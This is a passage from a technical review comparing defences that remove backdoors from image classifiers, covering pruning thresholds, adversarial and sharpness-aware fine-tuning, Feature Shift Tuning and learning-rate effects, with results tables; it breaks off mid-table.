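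The composite backdoor attack is an exception in these tests. This attack, one of two that work through the network's deeper features, still had an ASR of 21.6% after NFT and 27.8% after ANP. SIG is a partial exception. After NFT, its stripes almost never produced the target class, but the model recognised only 55% of the striped images correctly, compared with 87% of images with the BadNets patch. The stripes may simply obscure the picture, since they alter every pixel.

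OTBR, a data-free method presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, addresses the accuracy lost to pruning, which a defender with no images cannot restore by fine-tuning. It prunes a copy of the model heavily enough to remove the backdoor, then fuses this copy with the original. Before combining their weights, it matches the neurons of the two networks using optimal transport, a mathematical way of pairing items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The original contributes accuracy, and the pruned copy dilutes the response to the trigger. The pruning therefore does not have to select exactly the right neurons, because the fused model can recover useful ones removed by mistake.

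### Where to stop cutting

After ranking the neurons, the defender still has to decide how many to remove. Wu and Wang recommend using a fixed mask threshold rather than removing a fixed fraction of neurons. On BadNets models with four architectures, the fraction that worked varied, but any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 gave a low ASR and high accuracy.

That regularity did not hold for other triggers and poisoning rates. The first *BackdoorBench* paper applied ANP with one fixed threshold to SIG. ANP removed 328 neurons at 5% poisoning and 466 at 10%. In plots of the model's features, the poisoned images still clustered together after the smaller removal but not after the larger one. Whether the threshold was high enough therefore depended on the strength of the backdoor.

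A researcher can avoid this problem by trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the lowest ASR. The version of the benchmark's code that Xu and colleagues ran does this by considering all thresholds that lose no more than a tenth of the model's clean accuracy and selecting the one with the lowest ASR on the triggered test images. The invented figures below illustrate the effect of this rule.

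| Threshold | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| no pruning | 93% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 92.5% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 91.5% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 86% | 12% |

The benchmark's rule selects 0.3, so the benchmark reports an ASR of 3%. A real defender sees only the first two columns. If they accept a loss of two points of accuracy, they stop at 0.2, where the attack still succeeds 71% of the time. If they accept the largest loss allowed, they go on to 0.4, lose another four points and end with an ASR of 12%. A rise from 3% to 12% is plausible, because Wu and Wang saw the ASR climb again after heavier pruning when they had trained the masks only briefly.

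A defender could not tell from the clean accuracy column that 0.3 is the right threshold. To compute the last column, they would need the trigger and the target class, and anyone who had the trigger could train the model to ignore it. Choosing the threshold from the last column also makes the reported ASR too favourable, because it uses the same triggered images to select the model and to score it.

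This changes how to read the 2026 results, in which ANP cleared all 11 BadNets models and six of eight Blended ones. The results are good evidence for the first part of the claim, because in 17 of 19 models ANP's ranking contained a cut that removed the backdoor within the accuracy allowance. For the other two models, both Blended, no threshold that the benchmark tried was good enough, even with the ASR available for choosing among them. The results provide no evidence that a defender could have found the successful cuts.

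Xu and colleagues tested that separately, on 14 ResNet-18 models with BadNets at 5% poisoning. They chose the heaviest pruning that lost no more than two points of accuracy on the defender's own images. ANP cleared only three of the 14 models, and the average remaining attack success rate was 51%. When they always cut 20% of the neurons instead, ANP cleared five of eight models, but accuracy fell by 7.7 points on average and two models were ruined. On six more BadNets models, trained with a lower learning rate, ANP cut nothing under the two-point rule.

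The two-point limit is stricter than anything Wu and Wang proposed. It would have ruled out their repair of BadNets, which lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, but allowed their repairs of Blended and SIG. The three successes in 14 therefore show how ANP performs when the defender is cautious. With a looser limit, ANP would probably remove the backdoor from more models, but it would also lower accuracy more in models that never had one.

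A defender could instead plant a backdoor and use it to choose the threshold, as Wu and Wang suggest doing for the weight α. This may be unreliable, because the SIG trigger needed different treatment at two poisoning rates. A defender can copy an architecture and a training recipe, but doesn't know how many images an unknown attacker poisoned.

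## The view that better fine-tuning works for every trigger

Unlike pruning, fine-tuning doesn't require the defender to decide which neurons to cut and when to stop. Some researchers argue that it fails on strong backdoors only because it changes the model too little or in the wrong way. Zhu and colleagues argue that the change is too small because the backdoored model already fits the clean images. Min and colleagues argue that the change is in the wrong direction, because fine-tuning can improve the model's answers on clean images without much altering the features behind them. In the extrapolation experiment by Wei and colleagues, the ASR dropped once the model moved further along the line that fine-tuning had taken, which supports the explanation from Zhu and colleagues.

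On either account, a better method should remove both patch and image-wide triggers. Four proposed methods train the model to classify clean images correctly under conditions that make this harder. I-BAU perturbs the images, FT-SAM the weights, and a latent-shift method from 2025 the internal features. Feature Shift Tuning (FST) replaces the last layer's weights and keeps the new ones from returning to the original values.

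### I-BAU: one change that fools the model on every image

I-BAU stands for implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning, which Zeng, Chen and others introduced in 2022. The defender looks for a single pattern δ that, when added to every tuning image, causes as much error as possible, and then trains the model to resist it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\bigr).$$

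Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the $x_i$ are the n clean images with correct labels $y_i$, and C limits the size of the pattern. The defender alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the model fixed and adjust δ to raise the average loss.
2. Hold the labels fixed and adjust the model to lower the loss on the altered images.

The word "implicit" refers to a correction in the second step. The worst pattern changes when the model's parameters change, and I-BAU estimates this dependence and adds it to the gradient. The correction would be zero if the search always found the exact worst pattern, but a short search does not.

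I-BAU needs neither the trigger nor the target class. It assumes that a single pattern within the size limit, added to every image, affects the model much as the trigger does. If its search finds a different weakness, the model learns to resist that weakness and may keep the backdoor.

### Does a bounded pattern suit image-wide triggers better?

SIG fits the assumption best because it adds the same stripes to every image, except where pixel values are clipped to the valid range. Blended fits less well because it changes an image by αt − αx, where αt is a fixed pattern and −αx dims the original image. A patch replaces pixels, so the change it makes depends on the original pixels. A fixed pattern can still reproduce the patch by adding 1 wherever it is white and subtracting 1 wherever it is black, as long as the defender clips the results to the valid range. No fixed pattern can reproduce WaNet's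 warp.

How easily each trigger fits inside the limit depends on how the limit measures size. By the earlier calculation, even a 3×3 patch that turns black into white has a smaller Euclidean size than the sine wave, so the patch fits slightly more easily inside a Euclidean limit. The sine wave fits much more easily inside a limit on the change to each value, because it changes each value by at most 0.157 and the patch changes values by 1.

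Several groups have run I-BAU to compare it with their own methods. They include Zhu and colleagues; Min and colleagues; Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*; and Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*. Each cell below gives the ASR and, in brackets, the clean accuracy, both measured after the repair. A dash means the group reported no result.

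| Experimenters | Dataset and network | Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blended | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 4.5% (87.4%) | 6.0% (88.2%) | 1.3% (85.9%) |
| Karim and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 2.8% (86.0%) | 7.8% (89.1%) | 1.4% (83.6%) |
| Min and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5% | 1.8% (91.7%) | 43.5% (90.9%) | 85.0% (91.0%) |
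| Min and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 2.9% (92.0%) | 24.6% (90.1%) | 18.3% (92.2%) |
| Min and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 10.0% (91.1%) | 15.7% (90.9%) | 37.8% (90.3%) |
| Amula and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 1% | 1.8% (89.6%) | 2.3% (81.5%) | 18.0% (89.2%) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 95.9% (51.6%) | 26.3% (49.3%) | — |
| Karim and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 5% | 7.2% (54.4%) | 9.6% (54.7%) | 11.7% (53.7%) |

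In these results, image-wide triggers were not generally easier to remove than patch triggers. On CIFAR-10, BadNets had a lower final ASR than Blended in all six rows, though the gap was sometimes tiny. SIG, whose form suits the method best, still had an ASR of 85% in one setting. Plain fine-tuning with a simplified form of FT-SAM cut that backdoor's ASR to 2.0%, so the backdoor was not especially hard to remove.

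Amula and colleagues report a low ASR for Blended, but clean accuracy fell by 11.5 points, compared with 2.8 for BadNets. In Min and colleagues' experiment at the same poisoning rate, clean accuracy fell by only about five points on Blended, but the ASR was still 25% after the defense. The two experiments may show different points on the same trade-off between accuracy and backdoor removal.

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite order on Tiny ImageNet, where I-BAU barely reduced BadNets but removed most of Blended. They suggest that larger images make a bad pattern harder to find. A 64-by-64-pixel image has four times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and a search could easily miss a patch that occupies a few of them. But I-BAU also left LF at 94% and SSBA at 85% on that dataset, though both cover the whole image. Karim and colleagues reduced all three attacks in the table below 12%, with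 a different network and half the poisoning rate.

### FT-SAM: training at the worst nearby weights

FT-SAM, the method of Zhu and colleagues, leaves the images alone and disturbs the weights. SAM stands for sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing way of training models so that small changes in their weights do little harm. The defender looks for the nearby weights that perform worst on clean images, and lowers the loss there:

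$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\;L(w+\epsilon),\qquad T_w=\operatorname{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_d|).$$

The vector ε is the disturbance and L is the average loss on clean images. The matrix $T_w$ makes the limit ρ apply to relative changes, so a large weight may move further than a small one. If g is the gradient of the loss, a first-order approximation gives the worst disturbance directly:

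$$\epsilon_i=\rho\,\frac{w_i^2\,g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j (w_j g_j)^2}}.$$

When two weights have the same gradient and one is twice as large, it moves four times as far. Each training step then works like this:

1. Compute the gradient on a batch of clean images.
2. Move the weights by ε, which makes the model worse.
3. Compute a second gradient at that worse position.
4. Return to the original weights and take a step using the second gradient.

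The disturbance makes the model less confident about the clean images, which strengthens the weak gradients that limit ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues measured the gradients in the last convolutional layer and found them much larger than in ordinary fine-tuning. They were also larger for neurons that respond more to the trigger.

FT-SAM assumes that backdoor neurons have large weights. To check this, Zhu and colleagues compared the size of each neuron's weights with its trigger-activated change, the average difference in its activation between clean and triggered images. Neurons with larger weights tended to have larger changes in all ten attacks they examined, including BadNets, Blended and SIG. FT-SAM shrank the weights, especially in the neurons that reacted most to the trigger. The assumption does not depend on what the trigger looks like. However, the perturbation $\epsilon_i$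 is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the method does not perturb a neuron that is silent on every clean image unless changes in earlier layers make it active.

The next table uses the same format. Iwahana and colleagues also ran the method.

| Experimenters | Dataset and network | Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blended | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 1.6% (92.2%) | 4.9% (92.4%) | 0.8% (91.2%) |
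| Karim and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 3.7% (86.2%) | 2.1% (88.9%) | 0.7% (83.4%) |
| Iwahana and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10% | 2.8% (92.9%) | 4.5% (92.7%) | — |
| Amula and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 1% | 1.1% (92.3%) | 49.7% (93.0%) | 37.5% (93.2%) |
| Iwahana and colleagues | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 10% | 100% (95.2%) | 60.8% (94.6%) | — |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 0.2% (51.9%) | 1.0% (50.8%) | — |

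The case for FT-SAM is strong on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. Three groups used it to reduce the success rate of every attack in the table to under 5%, and two of them were testing it as a competitor to their own method. It also removed the other image-wide triggers that had resisted plain fine-tuning, leaving success rates of 3.8% for LF and 2.8% for SSBA.

This result does not hold at 1% poisoning, where Amula and colleagues found that the Blended attack kept about half of its success. The simplified version that Min and colleagues ran also became less effective against SIG as poisoning became rarer, leaving an ASR of 2.0% at a 5% rate, 17.3% at 1% and 61.9% at 0.5%. At 1%, it left BadNets with a higher ASR than Blended, the reverse of the order in the table. The BadNets backdoors also differed in initial strength, with an ASR of 89% in Amula and colleagues' tests and 100% in Min and colleagues'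 tests.

On GTSRB, the published results conflict even at 10% poisoning. Iwahana and colleagues could not reduce BadNets at all, while Karim and colleagues report 2.8% for BadNets and 5.0% for Blended. The radius ρ may be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues raised it from 2 on CIFAR-10 to 8 on GTSRB. Min and colleagues found both values too small for their own version and used 8 and 10 instead. If the radius is too small, much of a backdoor such as Blended or LF remains, and a defender who doesn't have the trigger cannot tell.

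Zhu and colleagues also used FT-SAM to repair models that ANP had already pruned. The comparison with plain fine-tuning starts from the same pruned models, so any difference comes from the training. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning:

| Repair | BadNets | Blended | LF | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP alone | 3.8% | 57.4% | 26.4% | 16.2% |
| ANP, then fine-tuning | 1.4% | 42.3% | 63.3% | 35.5% |
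| ANP, then FT-SAM | 1.1% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

Plain fine-tuning more than doubled the ASR of LF and SSBA, both image-wide triggers. Iwahana and colleagues had seen fine-tuning restore their sunflower patches after pruning, so it can raise the ASR of either kind of trigger. FT-SAM lowered the ASR of all four triggers, which supports the claim that how fine-tuning changes a model's parameters matters as well as the data it uses. But pruning first does not always help. When Zhu and colleagues used FT-SAM as the second stage of fine-pruning, it left LF at 17.4% and the LC patch at 33.8%, whereas FT-SAM alone had brought both below 4%.

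### Feature Shift Tuning: a new last layer that must differ from the old one

FST grew out of FE-tuning, the earlier test in which Min and colleagues gave the last layer random weights, froze it, and retrained only the layers before it (the feature extractor). A second variant, FT-init, also starts with random weights in the last layer but trains the whole network.

Freezing the last layer matters because a trainable one can adapt to the old features, so the network does not need to learn new ones. Freezing the old last layer did not work either. According to Min and colleagues, its weights kept the features from changing.

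FE-tuning removed far more of the backdoor, but it also lowered clean accuracy, by about three points for both BadNets and Blended at 1% poisoning. The random weights assign each class an arbitrary direction, and the network has to rearrange its features to fit those directions using only a small number of images.

FST lets the last layer learn but pushes it away from its old weights. Write φ for the feature extractor, w for the new last layer and $w^{\text{ori}}$ for the old one. The objective is

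$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\bigl(w^{\top}\varphi_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\bigr)+\alpha\,\langle w,\,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle\qquad\text{with}\quad\lVert w\rVert_2=\lVert w^{\text{ori}}\rVert_2 .$$

The inner product in the second term multiplies matching weights of the two layers and adds up the results. Without the constraint, increasing the new layer's length could make this term arbitrarily negative. When both layers have the same fixed length, the term depends only on the angle between them. The defender therefore rescales the new layer to the length of the old one after every step.

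A hypothetical example shows how this could disable a backdoor. Suppose the old last layer predicts "airplane" from one feature, which both real airplanes and the trigger activate. The penalty discourages the new layer from relying on that feature, so the network learns to represent airplanes with a different one. Because the tuning set contains no triggered images, the trigger may keep activating the old feature, which no longer leads to "airplane". The method assumes that the trigger won't also activate the new feature. It makes no assumption about how the trigger looks, but if the early layers process the trigger and airplanes in the same way, the trigger could activate the new feature too.

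All the results below are for ResNet-18. Before the repairs, the 1% victims on CIFAR-10 had clean accuracies of 94.5% to 95.1%.

| Repair and experimenters | Dataset | Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blended | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-init, Min and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 16.7% (93.4%) | 61.2% (93.9%) | 53.0% (93.9%) |
| FE-tuning, Min and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 3.2% (91.6%) | 8.5% (92.0%) | 1.7% (91.8%) |
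| FST, Min and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.0% (92.8%) | 0.2% (93.6%) | 0.0% (93.1%) |
| FST, Min and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.0% (93.2%) | 3.1% (92.9%) | 0.0% (93.2%) |
| FST, Min and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.0% (92.3%) | 0.3% (93.1%) | — |
| FST, Iwahana and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100% (93.5%) | 36.2% (93.1%) | — |
| FT-init, Min and colleagues | GTSRB | 1% | 99.9% (98.8%) | 93.3% (98.6%) | — |
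| FE-tuning, Min and colleagues | GTSRB | 1% | 0.0% (96.1%) | 88.7% (97.8%) | — |
| FST, Min and colleagues | GTSRB | 1% | 0.0% (96.3%) | 3.2% (97.4%) | — |
| FST, Iwahana and colleagues | GTSRB | 10% | 100% (89.5%) | 17.7% (89.5%) | — |

In its designers' tests, FST removed all three triggers at every rate they tried. The ASR of the LC patch, which had been the hardest backdoor for FE-tuning to remove, fell below 2%. Much of this effect comes from the penalty, because in tests on BadNets and Blended the ASR dropped below 5% as α rose from 0 to 0.1 and stayed there for larger values.

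Min and colleagues also tried attacks designed to mix backdoor features with clean ones. In two of them, the attacker poisons 150 images and adds others that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. With 150 such extra images, FST left an ASR of 0.3% for the patch version and 1.4% for the blended version. With 450, the patch version's ASR was only 54% before FST and 5.4% after it. In another pair of attacks, the attacker controls training and penalises any difference between backdoor and clean features. FST brought the ASR below 1% for both the patch and blended versions.

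The GTSRB results weaken the simple form of the argument. FE-tuning forces the features to change, and it eliminated BadNets but left Blended with an 89% attack success rate. Changing the features is therefore not enough, since a change that removes a patch trigger can leave an overlay almost untouched.

The two results from Iwahana and colleagues are a more serious problem for FST. They used the same α and found that BadNets survived completely on both datasets, at the poisoning rate where backdoors are supposed to be easiest to separate from clean features. Their Trojan patch kept an ASR of 80% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on GTSRB, while WaNet fell to 2% or less. The sunflower patches and the tuning images may each explain part of the difference. Min and colleagues tuned on images the victim had not been trained on, whereas Iwahana and colleagues describe theirs as 5% of the training dataset. If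 the victim had already learned those images, its existing features would separate them well, and a new last layer could fit them without much change to the rest of the network. Neither group tested that explanation.

### The latent-shift method: training against the trigger's internal effect

I-BAU searches for a substitute for the trigger among images, where patches, overlays and warps have little in common. In November 2025, Iwahana and colleagues proposed searching the latent representation instead, which is the list of numbers that the last layer receives. Any trigger has to change these numbers enough to make the last layer choose the target class.

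The defender computes, for every class k, the smallest shift $s_k$ that would send all the clean images to that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad (w_k-w_j)^{\top}\bigl(\varphi(x_i)+s_k\bigr)\ge 0\quad\text{for every image } i \text{ and every class } j\ne k .$$

The vectors $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes, with the constant terms left out. For a given rival class j, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so ten classes give nine conditions however many images there are. The problem has a single low point, and a standard solver finds the answer without training anything. With just one rival, the answer would be a step straight towards the boundary, of length

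$$\lVert s_k\rVert=\frac{\max_i\bigl[-(w_k-w_j)^{\top}\varphi(x_i)\bigr]}{\lVert w_k-w_j\rVert}.$$

If the hardest image trails by 6 and the difference between the weights has length 2, the shift has length 3.

Backdoor training tends to draw the boundary of the target class closer to the clean images, so the target class should need an unusually short shift. Iwahana and colleagues score each class by subtracting the average shift length from that class's shift length and dividing by the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, they pick the class that scores below −2. The target scored −2.35 in the BadNets model and −2.60 in the Blended model, while no class in a clean model scored below −1.48. The test identified the correct target for all six attacks on all three datasets.

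The last stage is fine-tuning with an extra term. Let p be the suspected target class and $s_p$ its shift:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\bigr)+\beta\,L\bigl(W^{\top}(\varphi(x_i)+s_p),\,y_i\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here W is the whole last layer. The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second trains it to give the right answer even after the shift. This approach assumes that a trigger moves most images by a small, similar amount in the same internal direction. Iwahana and colleagues compared the computed shift with the real trigger's effect on each neuron and found a strong correlation.

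They tested ResNet-18 models with 10% poisoning and a 5% tuning set, but did not include SIG. The values in brackets are again clean accuracies.

| Dataset | BadNets before | BadNets after | Blended before | Blended after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% (93.8%) | 10.9% (92.0%) | 99.9% (93.3%) | 1.7% (91.8%) |
| GTSRB | 100% (95.1%) | 6.8% (94.3%) | 99.5% (93.9%) | 7.1% (93.4%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100% (62.0%) | 0.0% (56.3%) | 100% (62.3%) | 0.0% (58.0%) |

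The method avoided the complete failures that FT-SAM and FST had on some of the same models. However, it did not bring BadNets below the 5% threshold on CIFAR-10, and on GTSRB it brought neither trigger below it. It reduced WaNet and Lira, two other image-wide triggers, to 0.5% or less on every dataset. It did the same for the Input-aware patch except on Tiny ImageNet, where 2.4% remained.

More clean data made the BadNets result on CIFAR-10 worse. The remaining ASR was 3.5% with a 1% tuning set, 10.9% with 5% and 14.2% with 10%, while the ASR for Blended stayed below 2% throughout. Plain fine-tuning had also restored this sunflower-patch backdoor after pruning, so the ordinary loss may be rebuilding what the extra term removes. The result may also be worse because the defender computes the shift only once. As the network changes, the trigger can begin to move the features in a direction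 that the fixed shift does not cover.

Finding the target class matters less for removal than for accuracy. When Iwahana and colleagues skipped that stage and used the shift of a random class at each step, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 16.1% for BadNets and 4.8% for Blended, and accuracy was one to two points lower. The test for finding the target class assumes there is only one. If two of ten classes were equally easy to reach and the other eight equally hard, each of the two would score exactly −2 and neither would count as suspicious. Iwahana and colleagues leave models with several target classes to future work.

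The weight β also has to be chosen for each dataset. Suitable values were 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2.0 for GTSRB. On GTSRB, smaller values failed to reduce some attacks, including BadNets and Blended, and the experimenters could see this only because they had the triggers.

### Three related methods

Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), from 2023, resembles I-BAU but finds a separate harmful change for each image. It keeps the changes that push the original backdoored model and the model being repaired into the same wrong answer, on the theory that these changes reflect the backdoor the two models share, and trains the repaired model to answer differently. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Iwahana and colleagues, with ResNet-18 and 10% poisoning, SAU reduced the attack success rate to 1.3% for BadNets and 0.8% for Blended. Clean accuracy fell by eight points for BadNets, the patch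 attack, and by 2.6 for Blended. On GTSRB, where FT-SAM and FST had both failed on BadNets, SAU brought both attacks below 0.5% and lost less than a point of clean accuracy on BadNets. In the 2026 re-runs, SAU cleared only four of eight Blended models.

Fisher-guided purification starts from the same idea as FT-SAM. Karim and colleagues found that the loss curves more sharply around a backdoored model's parameters than around a clean model's, and attribute this to the model having to learn two kinds of data at once. Measuring the curvature directly is expensive, so they use the Fisher information, which depends only on gradients. The objective is

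$$\min_\theta\;L(\theta)+\eta_F\operatorname{Tr}(F)+\frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2 .$$

The trace Tr(F) is the average squared length of the gradient of the correct class's log-probability, and lowering it moves the model to a flatter region. The last term keeps each parameter close to its original value $\bar\theta_i$, more strongly if clean predictions depend on that parameter. A faster version adjusts only the singular values of each weight matrix, which reduces the trainable numbers in one example layer from 819,200 to 256. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 and 10% poisoning, the method left an ASR of 1.9% for BadNets, 0.4% for Blended and 0.9% for SIG, with clean accuracies of 89.3%, 92.2% and 86.7%. Clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points for the patch trigger (BadNets) and by about two points for each image-wide trigger (Blended and SIG). The composite attack,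 which works through deeper features, still had an ASR of 14.6%.

The prototype-guided defence that Amula and colleagues presented at the ICCV conference in 2025 also works on internal features. The defender averages the features of each class to get its prototype, $P_c$ for class c and $P_t$ for the target. The extra loss compares two directions, the one from the class's prototype to an image's features and the one from that prototype to the target's:

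$$L_s=\cos\bigl(f(x)-P_c,\;P_t-P_c\bigr).$$

In this formula, f(x) stands for the features at a chosen layer. If the features of a frog image shift towards the airplane prototype, the loss rises, so training pushes them back. The method assumes that a trigger moves an image's features roughly towards the target class's prototype, and the two directions did line up well in the network's last group of layers. The basic version uses Neural Cleanse, whose search favours small triggers, to find the target class. Another version does not use Neural Cleanse.

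Their tests used 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. The defence left attack success at 0.8% for BadNets, 4.9% for Blended and 0.3% for SIG, but it reduced clean accuracy by 1.7, 7.0 and 5.7 points respectively. Removing Blended also reduced accuracy more than removing BadNets on the other three datasets where Amula and colleagues compared them. These results fit the idea that image-wide backdoors share more with ordinary features, but the results for two other attacks on CIFAR-10 do not. Removing WaNet, which warps the whole image, reduced accuracy by only 1.4 points, while removing Trojan, which Amula and colleagues class as a patch, reduced it by 9.4.

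## Does the trigger or the training decide the outcome?

In the 2026 re-runs, fine-tuning cleared BadNets from all 11 models in one set-up but from only one of eight in the other. Both set-ups used a 3×3 patch and the same target class, so the trigger can't explain the difference. The set-ups differ in how the attacker trained the model and how many images they poisoned. Other experiments also differ in how hard the defender fine-tunes. Several researchers have held the trigger fixed and varied these conditions.

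### The defender's learning rate

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step of fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues tried three rates on 14 ResNet-18 models with the BadNets patch at 5% poisoning. Before repair, the backdoors worked 96% to 97% of the time. The defender had ten epochs and a 5% tuning set. They also ran NAD and a form of fine-pruning that removes the least active channels from every convolutional layer, then fine-tunes at a learning rate of 0.01.

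| Repair | Setting | Models cleared | Average ASR left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | rate 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning | rate 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuning | rate 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 20% of channels | 10 of 14 | 6.2% |
| Fine-pruning | 30% of channels | 14 of 14 | 1.6% |
| NAD | teacher fine-tuned at 0.05 | 13 of 14 | 2.2% |

The first three rows differ only in learning rate. Fine-tuning removed the patch backdoor at 0.05 but not at 0.01, so a researcher who tested only one of these rates would wrongly conclude either that fine-tuning always removes this backdoor or that it never can.

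More epochs did not make up for smaller steps. Xu and colleagues suggest that a repair's effect broadly follows the sum of the learning rate over the whole run. Their rate falls to zero along a cosine curve, so its average is half the starting value, and ten epochs starting at 0.05 add up to 0.25. A hundred epochs at 0.01 add up to at least 0.5 if the batches are the same size. By that measure the longer run should have been the stronger repair, but it left an average ASR of 37% on eight models, so the size of the largest steps seems to matter more than the total.

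NAD also depends on the learning rate used to train its teacher. In the first version of the experiment, the teacher trained at 0.01 and kept the backdoor, so the student imitated a backdoored model. Raising the teacher's rate to 0.05 fixed this.

Fine-tuning can clear a backdoor without large steps if the defender prunes the model first. At a learning rate of 0.01, fine-tuning alone cleared none of the 14 models, but it cleared all of them after the defender had removed 30% of the channels. Where the defender prunes also matters. When Xu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer of their own backdoored models, as in the original 2018 procedure, they cleared the backdoor in none of 88 runs, whether they removed 10% of the channels or 95%.

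Fine-tuning with large steps reduces clean accuracy. A learning rate of 0.05 lowered it by 4.3 points on eight BadNets models and by 4.4 points on matching models that had never had a backdoor. The drop therefore comes from the size of the steps and has little to do with removing the patch backdoor.

### Super-fine-tuning

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, try to get the benefit of large steps without the loss of accuracy. They found that high learning rates make a model forget the trigger and low ones preserve its accuracy, so their schedule, super-fine-tuning, moves back and forth between the two:

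1. Raise the rate in a straight line from 0.0003 to 0.1, let it drop back to 0.0003, and repeat this for about ten epochs.
2. For the remaining epochs, do the same with a peak of only 0.001, which limits overfitting to the tuning images.

If each rise takes S steps, the rate after s steps in the first phase is

$$\eta(s)=0.0003+(0.1-0.0003)\,\frac{s}{S}.$$

About half the steps in each rise are therefore larger than 0.05, the rate that cleared all 14 models in the 2026 test.

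Sha and colleagues used backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 models from BackdoorBench with 10% poisoning. On CIFAR-10, they first fine-tuned the Blended model at the learning rate used to train it, and the ASR was still 97.8% after 100 epochs. Super-fine-tuning lowered the ASR from 99.8% to 8.1% and kept clean accuracy near 94%. For BadNets, which started at 95.4%, different parts of the paper give final values between 0.9% and 7.3%. The Blended model's final ASR of 8.1% is above the 5% threshold for counting a backdoor as cleared, though Sha and colleagues describe it as in line with the model's predictions on clean images.

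For these results, the defender had the entire clean training set, 20 times the usual amount. With a fifth of that set, the method still reduced Blended to 4.4%, but with a tenth it left Blended at 95.4%, and LF was also hard to remove. Fewer images also mean fewer steps per epoch, so this test does not show whether the method needed more varied images or more training steps.

Raising the peak rate from 0.1 to 0.3 largely solved the problem. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data, the ASR of Blended was 98.8% at the lower peak and 0.4% at the higher one. The higher peak also reduced clean accuracy, from 91.9% to 88.1% for the Blended model on CIFAR-10.

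The trigger still matters, because removing Blended and LF, both image-wide attacks, required a higher peak learning rate than removing the others. On this evidence, the trigger affects how large the steps must be, and the defender's learning rate determines whether they are large enough. That would explain much of the contrast in the 2026 re-runs, where the basic methods removed the backdoor in all 33 BadNets runs but in only 1 of 69 runs on four image-wide attacks. BackdoorBench's standard rate of 0.01 may be just enough for BadNets and too small for those four attacks.

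### The victim's training schedule

BackdoorBench trains most of its backdoored models for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and falls almost to zero. WaNet's learning rate never falls, because the first drop is set for epoch 100, when training is already over. The original WaNet code trains for much longer, and the benchmark shortened the run without moving the first drop earlier.

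Xu and colleagues swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The third column gives the accuracy of nearly identical models with no working backdoor, which shows the effect of the schedule alone. The last column counts runs of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD together.

| Attack | Victim's learning rate | Accuracy without a backdoor | Runs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
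| BadNets | falls (benchmark's setting) | 93.7% | 33 of 33 |
| BadNets | stays at 0.01 | 91.1% | 15 of 33 |
| WaNet | stays at 0.01 (benchmark's setting) | 91.5% | 21 of 24 |
| WaNet | falls | 94.2% | 33 of 33 |

WaNet has only 24 runs in the third row because Xu and colleagues excluded three of its 11 backdoors for having an ASR below 90% before any defence.

With the same patch, poisoning rate and defences, removal went from succeeding every time to succeeding less than half the time. Xu and colleagues designed the experiment to study clean accuracy and only describe the removal counts, so the difference should be tested separately. But the drop of 18 successes is large, and WaNet's backdoor was also easier to remove with a falling rate.

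### Other training settings

The attacker chooses the training schedule, among other things. Xu and colleagues had trained the victim models for 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 in the set-up where fine-tuning cleared only one of eight BadNets models. They then trained three new victims with the benchmark's learning rate, and three more with both its learning rate and its number of epochs. The table shows the average ASR before and after the defence.

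| Victim's training | ASR before | After fine-tuning | After NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 epochs at 0.1 | 96–97% | 37% | 48% |
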